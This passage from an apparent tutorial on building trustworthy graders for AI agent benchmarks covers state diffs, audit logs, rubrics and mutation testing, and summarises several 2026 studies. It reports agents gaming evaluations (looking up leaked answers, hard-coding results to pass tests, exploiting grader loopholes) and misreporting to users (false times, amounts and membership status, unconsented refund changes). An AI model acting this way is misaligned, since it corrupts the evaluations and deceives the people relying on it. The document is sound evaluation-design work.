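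The saved states also let a tester compare a failed run with a successful one on the same task. The last state both runs visited is where they diverged. From there, the failed run may have taken a wrong action, stopped too early, or continued when it should have stopped. For most agents, the most common wrong action was opening the wrong item.

WEBSTEP also checks whether a run used each type of action in a reference solution, such as searching or filtering. On its question-and-answer site, Claude used the required navigation steps 30 percentage points more often than OpenAI's agent but opened the required item pages 6.7 points less often. The reference is only one of the shortest routes, so this comparison can make an agent that succeeds another way seem to lack a skill.

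A shop owner can't easily add this kind of tracking to an existing application, because it relies on WEBSTEP's sites getting everything they display from the model. Even on those sites, a "revealed" fact is one that the site displayed, and the agent may not have noticed it.

### When a record changes during the run

The checks so far mostly assume that nobody else changes the data the agent relies on. In a real office, a colleague may move an appointment after the agent has read its location. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates such changes in a simulated workplace of 14 services, including a clinic portal, an insurance application, mail and a calendar.

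In the clinic task, the agent has to choose and confirm a suitable appointment. The portal first shows the agent where a session takes place. When the agent moves on to the booking form, the portal changes the location in the database without notifying the agent. The agent can still return to the sessions page, which would show the new location.

In the insurance task, the agent approves a claim according to the policy in force:

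approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a customer claims 900, the deductible is 100, and the limit falls from 1,000 to 600 after the agent has read it. The agent should approve 600, but if it relies on the old limit, it approves 800. If the limit instead rises from 600 to 1,000, the agent should approve 800, so an agent that copies the new limit and approves 1,000 is also wrong.

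EnvOS defines each planned change as ρ = (δ, τ, c, g), where δ is the change to the stored record, τ is the event that triggers it, c determines what the agent can see of it, and g ensures it happens only once. After the agent has been shown the old value, its next suitable request triggers the change.

The log then has to contain three events in order: the application serves the old value, the record changes, and the agent commits. In EnvOS, "commit" means the agent's consequential action, such as confirming the booking, and not the database operation of the same name. The final rows can't establish this order. Suppose the session moves from clinic A to clinic B and the agent's booking is for clinic A:

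| Order in the log | What happened |
|---|---|
| Serve, change, commit | The agent acted on information that had gone out of date |
| Change, serve, commit | The portal showed the new location, and the agent booked the wrong one anyway |
| Serve, commit, change | The booking was correct when the agent made it |

All three sequences leave the same rows, but only the first tests how the agent handles outdated information.

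### Served, delivered and understood

An entry in the access log shows that the server sent a page, but not that the harness passed it to the model, so EnvOS also archives the screenshots and text that it prepares for the model. The Claude models in the experiments had to open each screenshot as a file, and the harness recorded whether they did. None of these records can show whether a model understood the value.

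The definition of delivery affected the results of an earlier, exploratory clinic experiment with Claude Sonnet 5. Under the original rules, a run counted only if the model had opened the screenshot showing the updated record. In three failed runs, the model received the information as page text but didn't open the image. The team hadn't enforced the rule, and after seeing the results it changed the definition to include either text or image. The result was 6 successes in 10 runs. The original rule would have excluded the three failures, making it 6 in 7.

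Kadu and colleagues disclose both figures. They also point out that opening a screenshot is the agent's own behaviour, so excluding runs based on whether the agent opened one can remove the behaviour being tested. A tester should therefore define what counts as delivery before the first run, preferably in terms of what the harness does.

EnvOS checks whether a run is valid before it checks whether the agent succeeded. If the record changed at the wrong moment or the promised information never reached the model, the run doesn't count and the team may replace it. The team can make at most two replacements for each planned run and six per experiment, which limits how many awkward results it could discard. Using up all the allowed actions, 48 in the clinic task or 40 in the insurance task, counts as a failure.

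A valid run succeeds if it meets five requirements. The right-hand column applies them to the shop:

| Requirement | Where to find the evidence | Order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| The target record is correct | Stored data at the commit | The order is cancelled, with 80.00 refunded to card A |
| The agent commits exactly once | Event history | One cancellation and one refund |
| Nothing else changes | Snapshots before and after | Order 1043 is untouched |
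| The agent carries on with any steps due after the commit | Event history | No further steps in this task |
| The agent's final report matches the record | The report and the stored data | The agent doesn't report a refund to card B |

The insurance task uses only four requirements because it has no steps after the approval. The last requirement uses what the agent says, but a false claim can only cause a run to fail. The agent isn't required to go back to the original page, because it doesn't need to if it has already seen the current value.

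### How agents handled outdated information

In the clinic experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions. The location changed in all three, which differed only in what the portal showed at the confirmation step: nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the session's page, or both plus the current location. The insurance experiments used ten claims and compared showing no extra information with showing the current policy.

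| Task | Agent | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | not tested | 10/10 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | not tested | 9/10 |
| Insurance claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | not tested | 5/10 |

To compare two conditions, the team counted only the instances in which one succeeded and the other failed. Showing the reminder and showing the current location led to different results on 13 bookings, and showing the location succeeded on all 13. If each condition had been equally likely to succeed on each of these bookings, the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. For Sonnet's insurance claims, all eight such instances went the same way, which has a chance of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078, under the same assumption.

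Running many tests makes it more likely that one of them looks significant by chance, so Kadu and colleagues also applied Holm's correction to a family of 12 tests. This multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11 and so on. The clinic result remains significant at 0.0029. Sonnet's result, which has the third-smallest p-value, rises to 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

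This doesn't overturn Sonnet's result. The team had registered that comparison in advance as a single test, and put together the family of 12 tests only after seeing the insurance results. The team also never completed five of the 12. Without those five, the corrected figure would be 0.039, although such corrections are meant to prevent researchers from choosing which tests to drop afterwards. The improvement from one success to nine is large, but the comparison needs to be repeated on new claims.

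The logs help explain the scores. Only one of the 16 runs with a reminder followed the link. In the insurance task without extra information, Opus requested the policy again after the change in all ten runs, while Sonnet did so in one. But the insurance instruction, unlike the clinic one, mentions the policy in force at approval, which may prompt an agent to check again. The difference between Opus's 10/10 and 0/16 may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the tasks.

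It would also be unfair to say that the agent ignored an update in the 0/16 result, because nobody announced the change or told the agent to check the location again. The result reflects the booking form as much as the agent, since displaying one line of current information prevented nearly all the failures. The experiment can't show how much harm the change itself did, because the location changed in every condition.

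The samples are small, with one run per instance and condition. The agents worked through a restricted browser interface that supplied page text as well as screenshots. The team planned a screenshot-only insurance version but stopped before running any model, because some pages didn't fit on the screen and a few values were illegible.

### What makes a log trustworthy

A log can support a verdict only if it includes the relevant actions and records enough about each one. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, measure these separately. The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for the actions it covers:

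- ACR = covered actions / relevant actions
- RF = (1 / covered actions) × Σ (necessary fields recorded / necessary fields), summed over the covered actions

The run that began with order 1043 has four relevant actions: two cancellations, a restoration and a refund. Suppose reconstructing each one requires the account, the action and the order number, and the refund also requires the amount and the card. The shop's access log has an entry for every action, but each entry gives only the action and the order number. A poorly designed audit trail might record refunds in full but omit the other actions.

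| Evidence | ACR | RF |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | 4/4 = 1 | (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.60 |
| Audit trail with refunds only | 1/4 = 0.25 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Both together | 4/4 = 1 | (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 5/5) / 4 = 0.75 |

The access log records the detour through order 1043, which is missing from the audit trail, but only the audit trail shows where the money went. Even together, they don't identify the account that made the cancellations.

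An audit log can be fairly complete on average and still lack a field needed to check a particular rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if that field is missing from every relevant entry, no number of other entries is enough to determine whether the rule was followed. A log check therefore needs an "undecidable" result as well as pass and fail.

EnvOS's earlier clinic experiments had this problem. The agent was allowed to book the nearest later slot if its first choice was taken, so a checker needed a record of which slots were free at the time. None of the 82 archived attempts contained the full list of free slots. The team's separately written scorer could confirm that all 46 successful runs had booked the right clinic, but not that any of them was a complete success. The later experiment saved the data needed to check availability, although scoring still relied on the assumption that the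 booking didn't clash with the patient's calendar.

Missing entries are harder to notice than missing fields. If the log contains nothing about order 1043, either the agent left it alone or the logging failed. A tester can write a known test event at the start and end of each run to confirm the log was working. The tester can also apply the logged changes to the first snapshot and compare the result with the second. A mismatch means the log is incomplete or something bypassed it. But this comparison can't detect two missing entries that undo each other, such as the cancellation and restoration of order 1043. Numbering the entries consecutively would expose that loss as a gap in the numbers.

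The agent must also be unable to edit the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- **None:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Append-only:** users can add entries but can't delete or reorder them.
- **Hash-chained:** each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so changing one breaks the links after it.
- **Signed:** a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that wrote them.

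In the shop, a separate database account should own the audit table, and the shop's account should only be able to add rows to it. An agent that obtained the shop's password could still add false entries, so the agent's machine shouldn't hold that password. The harness should also copy each entry to another machine as it arrives. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash, so hash-chaining will reveal such a rewrite only if the tester has stored the latest hash elsewhere.

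An agent that could read EnvOS's files might learn about a change before it happened. Kadu and colleagues ran the agent under its own operating-system account and tried 28 ways to reach planted test files, including going through the browser and asking the model to fetch them. None worked.

Strong protection against tampering needn't slow a run down much. Aegis, a tool by some of the *Auditable Agents* team, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The records contain only the agent's requests and the responses, so a grader would still need the application's own data to confirm the result. The protection also has to be in place from the start of the run, because a signature added afterward can't show that the log wasn't altered before signing.

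## What state and logs cannot show

Suppose an agent cancels order 1042, refunds 80.00 to card A and changes nothing else. The audit log is complete and shows one cancellation followed by one refund. The agent then tells the customer in the shop's chat window that 90.00 is on its way to the card. The state check and the log check both pass this run, but the customer now expects 10.00 more than the agent refunded. A better query on `refunds` wouldn't catch the error, because the refund itself is correct.

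### What the agent tells the user

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench run with much the same fault. A customer wanted to move a trip to the next day in the cheapest economy seats. The agent, Kimi-K2-Thinking, booked the flights in the reference solution, so the database matched the golden state and the run earned full marks. But the agent had told the customer that the second flight left at 5:00 PM, six hours earlier than the 23:00 in the tool result, and the customer had agreed to that time. τ-bench searches the agent's replies for figures that the customer asked for, but a false figure elsewhere in the conversation doesn't fail the run.

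Code can catch many errors of this kind. For order 1042, it can extract every amount from the agent's messages and check whether it appears in the stored rows; 90.00 does not. It should check every message, not just the last one, because Kimi gave the wrong time before the customer agreed to the change. A mismatch should lead to a review of the run rather than an automatic failure, since an agent may properly mention an amount that isn't in those rows, such as the price of a replacement. If a misstatement contains no number, such as "you'll get it as store credit", a person or a model needs to compare it with the refund row.

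### Effects outside the monitored system

A snapshot covers only the systems the tester copied. If an agent pastes the customer's name and address into a public website to format a letter, the shop's tables and logs look the same as they would if it hadn't.

The best remedy is to include more outside systems in the test. The tester can replace the card processor and the mail provider with stand-ins that keep their own records, and route the rest of the agent's traffic through a proxy that logs or blocks each request. The proxy needs access to the decrypted contents to record what the agent sent, and blocking too much can remove a legitimate way of doing the task.

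An agent can also cause harm through what it tells other people. In another τ-bench run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but handed her over to a human colleague with a note calling her a "Gold member". It had changed nothing in the database, so it passed. Cao and colleagues point out that a colleague who trusted the note would pay compensation to someone who isn't entitled to it. The benchmark has no such colleague, so the damage would never appear in the database. But if the test environment stores the note, code can compare the membership level in it with the one in the profile.

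### Tone and layout

Sometimes the database contains the evidence, but there is no rule for grading it. For example, the shop's `outbox` table holds the full text of the confirmation e-mail. Code can check whether the e-mail contains 80.00, but not whether a customer would find the wording rude.

The tester can often turn part of such a requirement into a fact that code can check. "The slide should be readable" might become a minimum font size and a ban on overlapping text boxes. For the rest, the tester can give a human or model judge the stored e-mail or finished slide, without the agent's account of it, and ask one specific question.

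A question that every agent passes gives little information. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 rate tone, and all three agents got a perfect score in both the airline and retail halves of τ-bench. The agents may all have been polite, or the judge may have been too lenient. A tester can check the judge by having it rate a few deliberately rude replies as well.

### Rules about conduct

Many rules require a step before the agent acts, such as getting a "yes" from the customer before issuing a refund. Skipping that step changes neither the stored rows nor the log entries.

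Kimi broke a rule like this in the run with the wrong departure time. The customer had asked for the refund to go to a certificate, a kind of travel voucher. The system refused, and Kimi switched to a gift card without asking. The reference solution also used the gift card, so the final data did not show the violation.

To count such cases, Cao and colleagues developed procedure-aware evaluation. It sorts an agent's actions into reading data, writing data and communicating, and then compares them with one another and with the policy. Their strict score is

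U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_ec · I_df · I_intent · I_qf,

where U is 1 if the benchmark passes the run, and each of the other factors is 1 if the run meets a condition:

| Factor | Condition |
|---|---|
| I_pc | The agent's actions follow the policy |
| I_pf | What the agent says about the policy is true |
| I_ec | The agent did what it claims to have done |
| I_df | The data it reports match the tool results |
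| I_intent | It respects what the customer asked for |
| I_qf | It answers the customer's questions or explains why not |

A run that passes the benchmark but fails any of these conditions is a "corrupt success". GPT-5 used the policy, the reference solution and the full transcript to judge whether runs met the conditions. Each agent attempted every task four times.

| Agent | Domain | Passed by τ-bench | Also met all six conditions | Share of successes rejected |
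|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but lower on the strict one. Many of the violations the judge found could never appear in a database, such as false statements about policy or data. In the airline runs, these made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's.

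The strict score treats every violation alike, so the last column doesn't measure how often the agents did harm. One Kimi run failed because the agent said that basic economy tickets can't be changed and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. It counts the same as a Mistral run in which the customer agreed to 69 dollars and the agent charged 209. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. But the team manually reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt and confirmed 124, so it is well established that a state check can pass runs in which the agent broke a rule. The review can't show how many violations the judge missed.

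One of those runs exposed a fault in the benchmark. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a basic economy ticket and offered the customer a new booking for 186 dollars. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent never got a turn to book. τ-bench passed the run because the database was unchanged, and would have failed it if the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed.

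The most reliable way to check a conduct rule is to log the event it depends on. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) does this for tasks where the agent must ask the requester something before acting. A trusted program delivers the requester's answer and links it to the agent's question and the task, so code can check that the answer came before the action. The shop could also store the customer's "yes" with the amount it refers to, and require that record before each refund.

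The log can then also show that an answer never came. In six completed runs with no answer available, a check of the final document alone failed all six. Gao's full check found one violation and left the other five unresolved, because the missing answer would have determined which document was right.

### How the agent came by the right result

An agent can also reach the right result in a way that makes the run worthless as a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples found in transcripts. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used a language model to search 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks for behaviour that the scores might hide.

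In eight runs on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in its dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The search also showed that an agent program in τ-bench's official code included actual test tasks among its worked examples. The team had to discard its runs with that program, which had cost about $1,000.

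On three of the benchmarks, 40% to 56% of the agent's failures involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Agents also paid for flights with the wrong credit card. A state diff can reveal that mistake if the database records which card was used, but the outcome score counts it like any other failure.

Human reviewers checked 116 of the flagged transcripts and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They checked flags for breaking instructions and for verifying results, but not those for shortcuts. Kapoor and colleagues also didn't measure how many cases the search missed. The eight runs therefore prove that agents look up answers, but not how often.

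Finding the answer in a transcript doesn't prove that the agent relied on it, since it might have solved the task anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, call this missing piece "success provenance": whether a success rests on the information that the benchmark meant the agent to use, or on an answer it picked up during the run. They test it by giving an agent the same question under three conditions:

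- **CLEAN:** the agent has only the information that the benchmark intends it to have.
- **GOLD:** one of the sources also states the correct answer.
- **SHAM:** the same source states a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

GOLD minus CLEAN measures how much the score rises when the answer is available. But an extra source might change an agent's behaviour whatever it contains, so the more important comparison is GOLD minus SHAM, where only the stated answer differs. Three open models each answered 135 Wikipedia-based questions through four kinds of interface, such as a search tool and a memory store, giving 540 runs per model and condition.

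| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The models' success depended on the planted answer. SHAM is seven to eight points below CLEAN, so part of the last column comes from wrong answers misleading the models rather than correct ones helping them. The planted answers also hid a real difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points under CLEAN but trailed it by 0.6 under GOLD, and the 0.6-point gap is too small to establish a reversal.

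A simpler approach is to search each transcript for a source that contains both the question's words and the agent's answer. Luo and Peng scored each source by multiplying the share of the question's words it contained by the share of the answer's words. They measured the detector by AUROC, the chance that a run that used the planted answer scores higher than an honest success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When one source gave the whole answer, the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.97. Luo and Peng then split the answer between two sources. For example, one said that a film was dedicated to a person identified only by a code, and the other matched the code to a name. GOLD still beat SHAM by 11.8 and 14.6 points for the two models tested, but the detector's AUROC fell to 0.38 and 0.14. A search for leaked answers can therefore miss an agent that combines an answer from several pages.

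The experiment used small models answering factual questions, and the researchers planted every answer. It shows that the method can detect dependence on a leaked answer, but it doesn't measure how common such leaks are in computer-use benchmarks. The method also gives an average over many runs, so it can't show where the result of any single run came from.

The same design would work in the shop. Suppose a set-up script sometimes leaves a file on the agent's desktop that lists the expected refund. The tester could run the task without the file, with a file that says card A, and with one that says card B. If the order page lists card A, an agent that reads the page should refund card A each time. If refunds go to card B only when the file says so, the agent is following the file. Deleting the file would fix the set-up, and the comparison would show whether earlier scores depended on the file.

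An agent can reach the right answer in ways that leave no evidence. It may remember the answer from training, and the CLEAN condition would count that as an honest success. Or it may cancel order 1042 because it is the first line in the list, without reading the number. The agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide. Kimi's reasoning had the right departure time, but its message to the customer gave the wrong one. Instead, the tester can change the amounts and put order 1043 first. An agent that relies on memory or position will then start to fail.

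### Adding a narrow rubric

For the few requirements that depend on the agent's words, a benchmark can add a short rubric to the state oracle.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks. Code compares the final database with a golden state in every task. In 30 tasks, a model judge also answers one or more yes-or-no questions about the agent's final reply. As in τ-bench, a run passes only if every check passes.

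A task gets a rubric only if the agent must tell the user something, or keep something from them, and the database can't show whether it did. In some hotel tasks, for example, the agent mustn't reveal a confidential classification of the hotel. General writing quality isn't a reason to add a rubric. The team assigned the rubrics while writing the tasks, so the tested models' results couldn't influence which tasks have them.

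The database differed from the golden state in 99% of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, so at most 1% of these failures can have depended on the judge alone. A grader that checked only whether a run ended cleanly after at least one action that changed data would have accepted 81% of the failed runs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that on the other 477 tasks, an agent can make the right changes, misreport them to the user and still pass. They accept this because a rubric on every task would make the verdicts vary with the judge. That is reasonable for free-form replies, but code could check amounts and dates without adding this variation. A rubric on the final reply also can't catch a false statement that the agent made earlier and didn't repeat.

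For order 1042, the rubric could be the single question "Does any message to the customer contradict this refund row?" The judge would receive the agent's messages and the row from `refunds`. It wouldn't have to decide whether the refund exists, which judges often get wrong when they read transcripts and screenshots.

### Whether a model-judged part spoils the verdict

A single rubric question graded by a model is enough to make the combined verdict depend on a model judge. Replacing the judge in Thinkingbox can change the score even when every agent did exactly the same things. That judge is also the model that plays the simulated user, and it comes from the same company as some of the agents it grades.

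But because a run must pass every check, the judge can fail a run that the state oracle passed but cannot pass one that left the database wrong. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have rubrics, so even a judge that was always wrong could change the overall score by at most 5.9 points. Within the two domains that contain all the rubrics, the limit is higher, at 15 tasks out of 104, or about 14 points. In procedure-aware evaluation, by contrast, the judge reads every run, and its verdicts cut Mistral's retail score from 68% to 16%.

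The benchmark can also report the state, log and reply results separately. For the run with the false 90.00, the record would be "state: pass, log: pass, reply: fail". A reader who distrusts the judge can ignore the reply result and still use the other two, which no model influenced. Gao similarly keeps a separate result for each obligation and marks one as unresolved when there isn't enough evidence to decide it, so a missing fact about one requirement doesn't hide an established violation of another.

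Separate reporting answers the objection only if the benchmark publishes the state result for every run and doesn't describe the combined score as independent. Leaving out the rubric also distorts the score, because the run with the false 90.00 then counts as a full success. Code should check the reply wherever it can. For other replies, a separate result from a fallible judge is more useful than no result, as long as the tester has measured the judge's errors on that question.

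### Where each failure shows

The table assumes that the tester has both snapshots, a complete audit log and the full transcript, but no proxy.

| Failure | Where it shows | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds card B | State | Check the state diff |
| It cancels order 1043 and then restores it | Logs | Check the logged events |
| The confirmation e-mail is rude | State, but code can't judge it | Put one question to a person or a model about the stored text |
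| It tells the customer that 90.00 is coming | Only in the transcript | Compare amounts by code and use a narrow rubric for the rest |
| It issues a refund without asking the customer | Only in the transcript | Store the customer's consent as an event |
| It pastes the customer's address into an outside website | Only in the transcript | Log or block outside traffic |
| It copies the expected result from a leaked file | Only in the transcript, which can't prove that the agent relied on the file | Remove the file and compare runs with a true and a false version |
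| It remembers the answer from training | Nowhere | Change the data |
| It picks the right order by luck | Nowhere | Change the order of the list and repeat the task |

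## Testing the grader before using it

Testers learn little about a new check by trying it first on a real agent. They don't know the correct verdict in advance, so if the run fails, the fault may lie with either the agent or the check. Software testers solve this problem by giving a program inputs whose correct outputs they already know. For a state oracle, these inputs are runs with a known verdict, and a script can perform most of them without an AI model.

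### Runs with a known verdict

For order 1042, a test set could contain these eight runs:

| Test run | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution: cancel the order and refund 80.00 to card A | Pass | The check is too strict, or the task is impossible |
| Do nothing: open the shop and stop | Fail | The check accepts an untouched database |
| Claim only: change nothing and report a refund | Fail | The verdict depends on the agent's own account |
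| Near miss: refund card B | Fail | The check ignores the card |
| Near miss: enter the refund twice | Fail | The check doesn't count refunds |
| Near miss: also cancel order 1043 | Fail | The check overlooks collateral changes |
| Valid alternative: add an internal note | Pass | The allowed list is too short |
| Broken evidence: rename the `refunds` table before grading | Error | The code turns a failed query into a verdict |

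The tester can easily produce near misses by editing one value in a copy of the snapshot that the reference solution leaves. But an edited snapshot may contain a combination of rows that the shop could never produce, so a script should also carry out a few near misses through the interface.

The reference solution is worth rerunning long after release, because a check that works at first can break later. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled a checklist for benchmark builders and applied it to ten benchmarks. They found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. The agent UI-TARS's score on that section was therefore 28 percentage points too low.

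Near misses can also test whether a task separates real ability from a shortcut. For EnvOS's insurance task, Kadu and colleagues wrote a script that approved the current policy limit without calculating the eligible amount. When the form displayed the current policy, the script got seven of the ten claims right and failed the three in which the limit had risen above the eligible amount. If the test had contained only the other seven claims, a perfect score would not have shown whether an agent could do the calculation.

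The shop has the same weakness if every task asks for a full refund. An agent that always refunds the order total would pass them all, so the set needs at least one task in which the customer keeps an item.

### Passing without doing the task

The easiest test is to grade an agent that does nothing, and well-known benchmarks have failed it. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks were intentionally impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

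The two agents may have passed different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the GPT-4o agent was worse than useless. But unless the benchmark reports possible and impossible tasks separately, a reader can't tell how much of the GPT-4o agent's 35% score comes from knowing the ticketing rules.

In WebArena, an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks. The model judge accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A".

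The tester should also run a script that declares every task impossible, and publish its score and the do-nothing score beside the real agents' scores. When Zhu and colleagues reviewed τ-bench and WebArena, neither benchmark had a published score for a trivial agent.

An agent can also pass some τ-bench tasks by pasting the entire database into its reply. This works in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, where the expected answer is text copied from the database.

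Log checks need a similar test, using an entry that looks like success but isn't. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, includes a type of attack in which the agent makes the database pause and infers stored data from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`. But a query can contain that command without the database executing it, so an agent could pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in a query. The mistake inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. The shop's log check would have the same fault if it counted refund requests in the web access log as refunds.

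Zhu and colleagues found another fault in CVE-Bench because mock runs kept passing. The task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server. Agents on the same internal network could therefore pass by contacting it themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked direct access. Tasks that every agent passes should be checked as carefully as tasks that every agent fails.

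### Breaking the check on purpose

A check may give the right verdict on all eight test runs and still contain a fault that none of them exposes. Mutation testing looks for such gaps. The tester puts a small fault into the check, runs the tests again and sees whether any verdict changes. For order 1042:

| Fault put into the check | A test run that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The refund condition no longer mentions the card | The refund to card B passes |
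| "Exactly one refund" becomes "at least one" | The double refund passes |
| Unexplained changes no longer fail a run | The run that also cancels order 1043 passes |
| Internal notes disappear from the allowed list | The run with a note fails |
| The check always returns "pass" | The run that does nothing passes |
| A failed query counts as a pass | The run with the renamed table passes |

Without the renamed table, the last fault would go unnoticed, since every query works in the other seven runs.

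Chen applied this method to τ-bench's reward function. The tests need only four things from a benchmark: a way to create a fresh environment for a task, a way to summarize the graded data for comparison, a way to call the grader, and the location of the grader's code so the tester can insert faults. Five of the eight tests are invariants, which must hold for every task, and the other three are controls with a known verdict.

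| Test | What must be true |
|---|---|
| INV-1 | Calling the grader doesn't change the data it grades |
| INV-2 | Two calls in a row give the same verdict and leave the same data |
| INV-3 | The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the harness grades runs |
| INV-4 | If the grader crashes partway through, it restores the data and reports the error |
| INV-5 | After a run ends, the data are as the agent left them, and nothing has added further actions to the record |
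| CTL-1 | A run that does nothing fails, and so does one that gives the required answers without making the required changes |
| CTL-2 | The reference solution passes |
| CTL-3 | An accepted alternative spelling of a required answer passes |

Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the reward function, covering seven classes of defect, and tried each on three targets (τ-bench's retail half, its airline half and a small artificial domain), for a total of 63 combinations. No test can catch a fault that doesn't change the grader's behavior on a given target, so Chen compared each version with the correct grader on a set of probes. They differed in 57 combinations, and the tests detected 54 of these.

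| Class of defect | Combinations | Tests that caught at least one version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the data and never restores it | 9 | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5, CTL-1, CTL-2 |
| Restores the data only if grading succeeds | 9 | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5, CTL-2, CTL-3 |
| Restores the data but not the list of actions | 9 | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5 |
| Gives verdicts that depend on grading order | 9 | INV-3 |
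| Always passes the run | 9 | CTL-1 |
| Ignores the database | 7 | CTL-1 |
| Compares answers too literally | 5 | CTL-3 |

The control with a do-nothing or claim-only run made 15 detections that no other test made, followed by INV-3 with nine, INV-4 with six and CTL-3 with five. The remaining four tests caught nothing that the other tests missed. Both invariants and controls are still necessary, because a grader that always returns "pass" can leave the data untouched and satisfy every invariant, while one that damages the data may still return the right verdict on every control.

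All three misses were of the same faulty version, one on each target. That version catches its own exception, so the error never leaves the grader. INV-4 tests what happens when an error leaves the grader, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. Kadu and colleagues use a stricter rule in EnvOS. Each check of a new task returns "pass", "violation" or "monitor error", and a task isn't admitted if any of its checks couldn't run. That rule would have drawn attention to INV-4's missing result.

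The tests raised no false alarms on the unmodified grader, a repaired copy of τ-bench's. They found 54 of 57 faults, but Chen wrote all the faults, so that rate isn't an estimate of how many unknown defects the tests would find. The two halves of τ-bench also share one grading program, so they aren't independent evidence that the tests work elsewhere.

### How τ-bench's grader changed what it graded

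The defect that never restores the data is a reproduction of one that Chen had found in τ-bench itself. The original reward function works as follows:

1. The agent finishes, and the database holds its result, S₁.
2. The function computes the hash of S₁.
3. It resets the database to the starting state S₀ and replays the reference actions, which produces the golden state G.
4. It computes the hash of G, compares the two hashes and returns a verdict.
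5. It ends without putting S₁ back, so the database now holds G.

The verdict is correct because the function hashed the agent's result before the reset. τ-bench's own runner uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the defect doesn't affect its scores.

But Chen's harness graded each run separately after the conversation ended. By then the function had already run once, so the second call compared G with G, and an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

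The harness recorded 4,194 of the 4,320 retail runs as passing the database check and 126 as failing it. The function didn't make its early call in the 137 runs that hit the step limit, so the verdicts on those runs were sound. Those runs could account for all 126 failures, so it seems that every run that ended normally passed automatically.

Chen couldn't repeat the runs, because the model provider offered no fixed seeds or permanent model versions, but the harness had saved every tool call. Replaying the calls on a clean database reproduced all 137 step-limit verdicts and matched all 33,402 recorded tool outputs character for character. Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the agent to give the customer certain information, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

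No run changed from failure to success, but the correction affected some agents more than others:

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

In the corrected scores, DeepSeek dropped from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.28 points was too small to be meaningful. The gap between the two Qwen models now ahead of it is also within the margin of error, but both lead DeepSeek by more than seven points, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The recorded scores would have misled someone choosing between these agents, at least for the 30 tasks in the sample.

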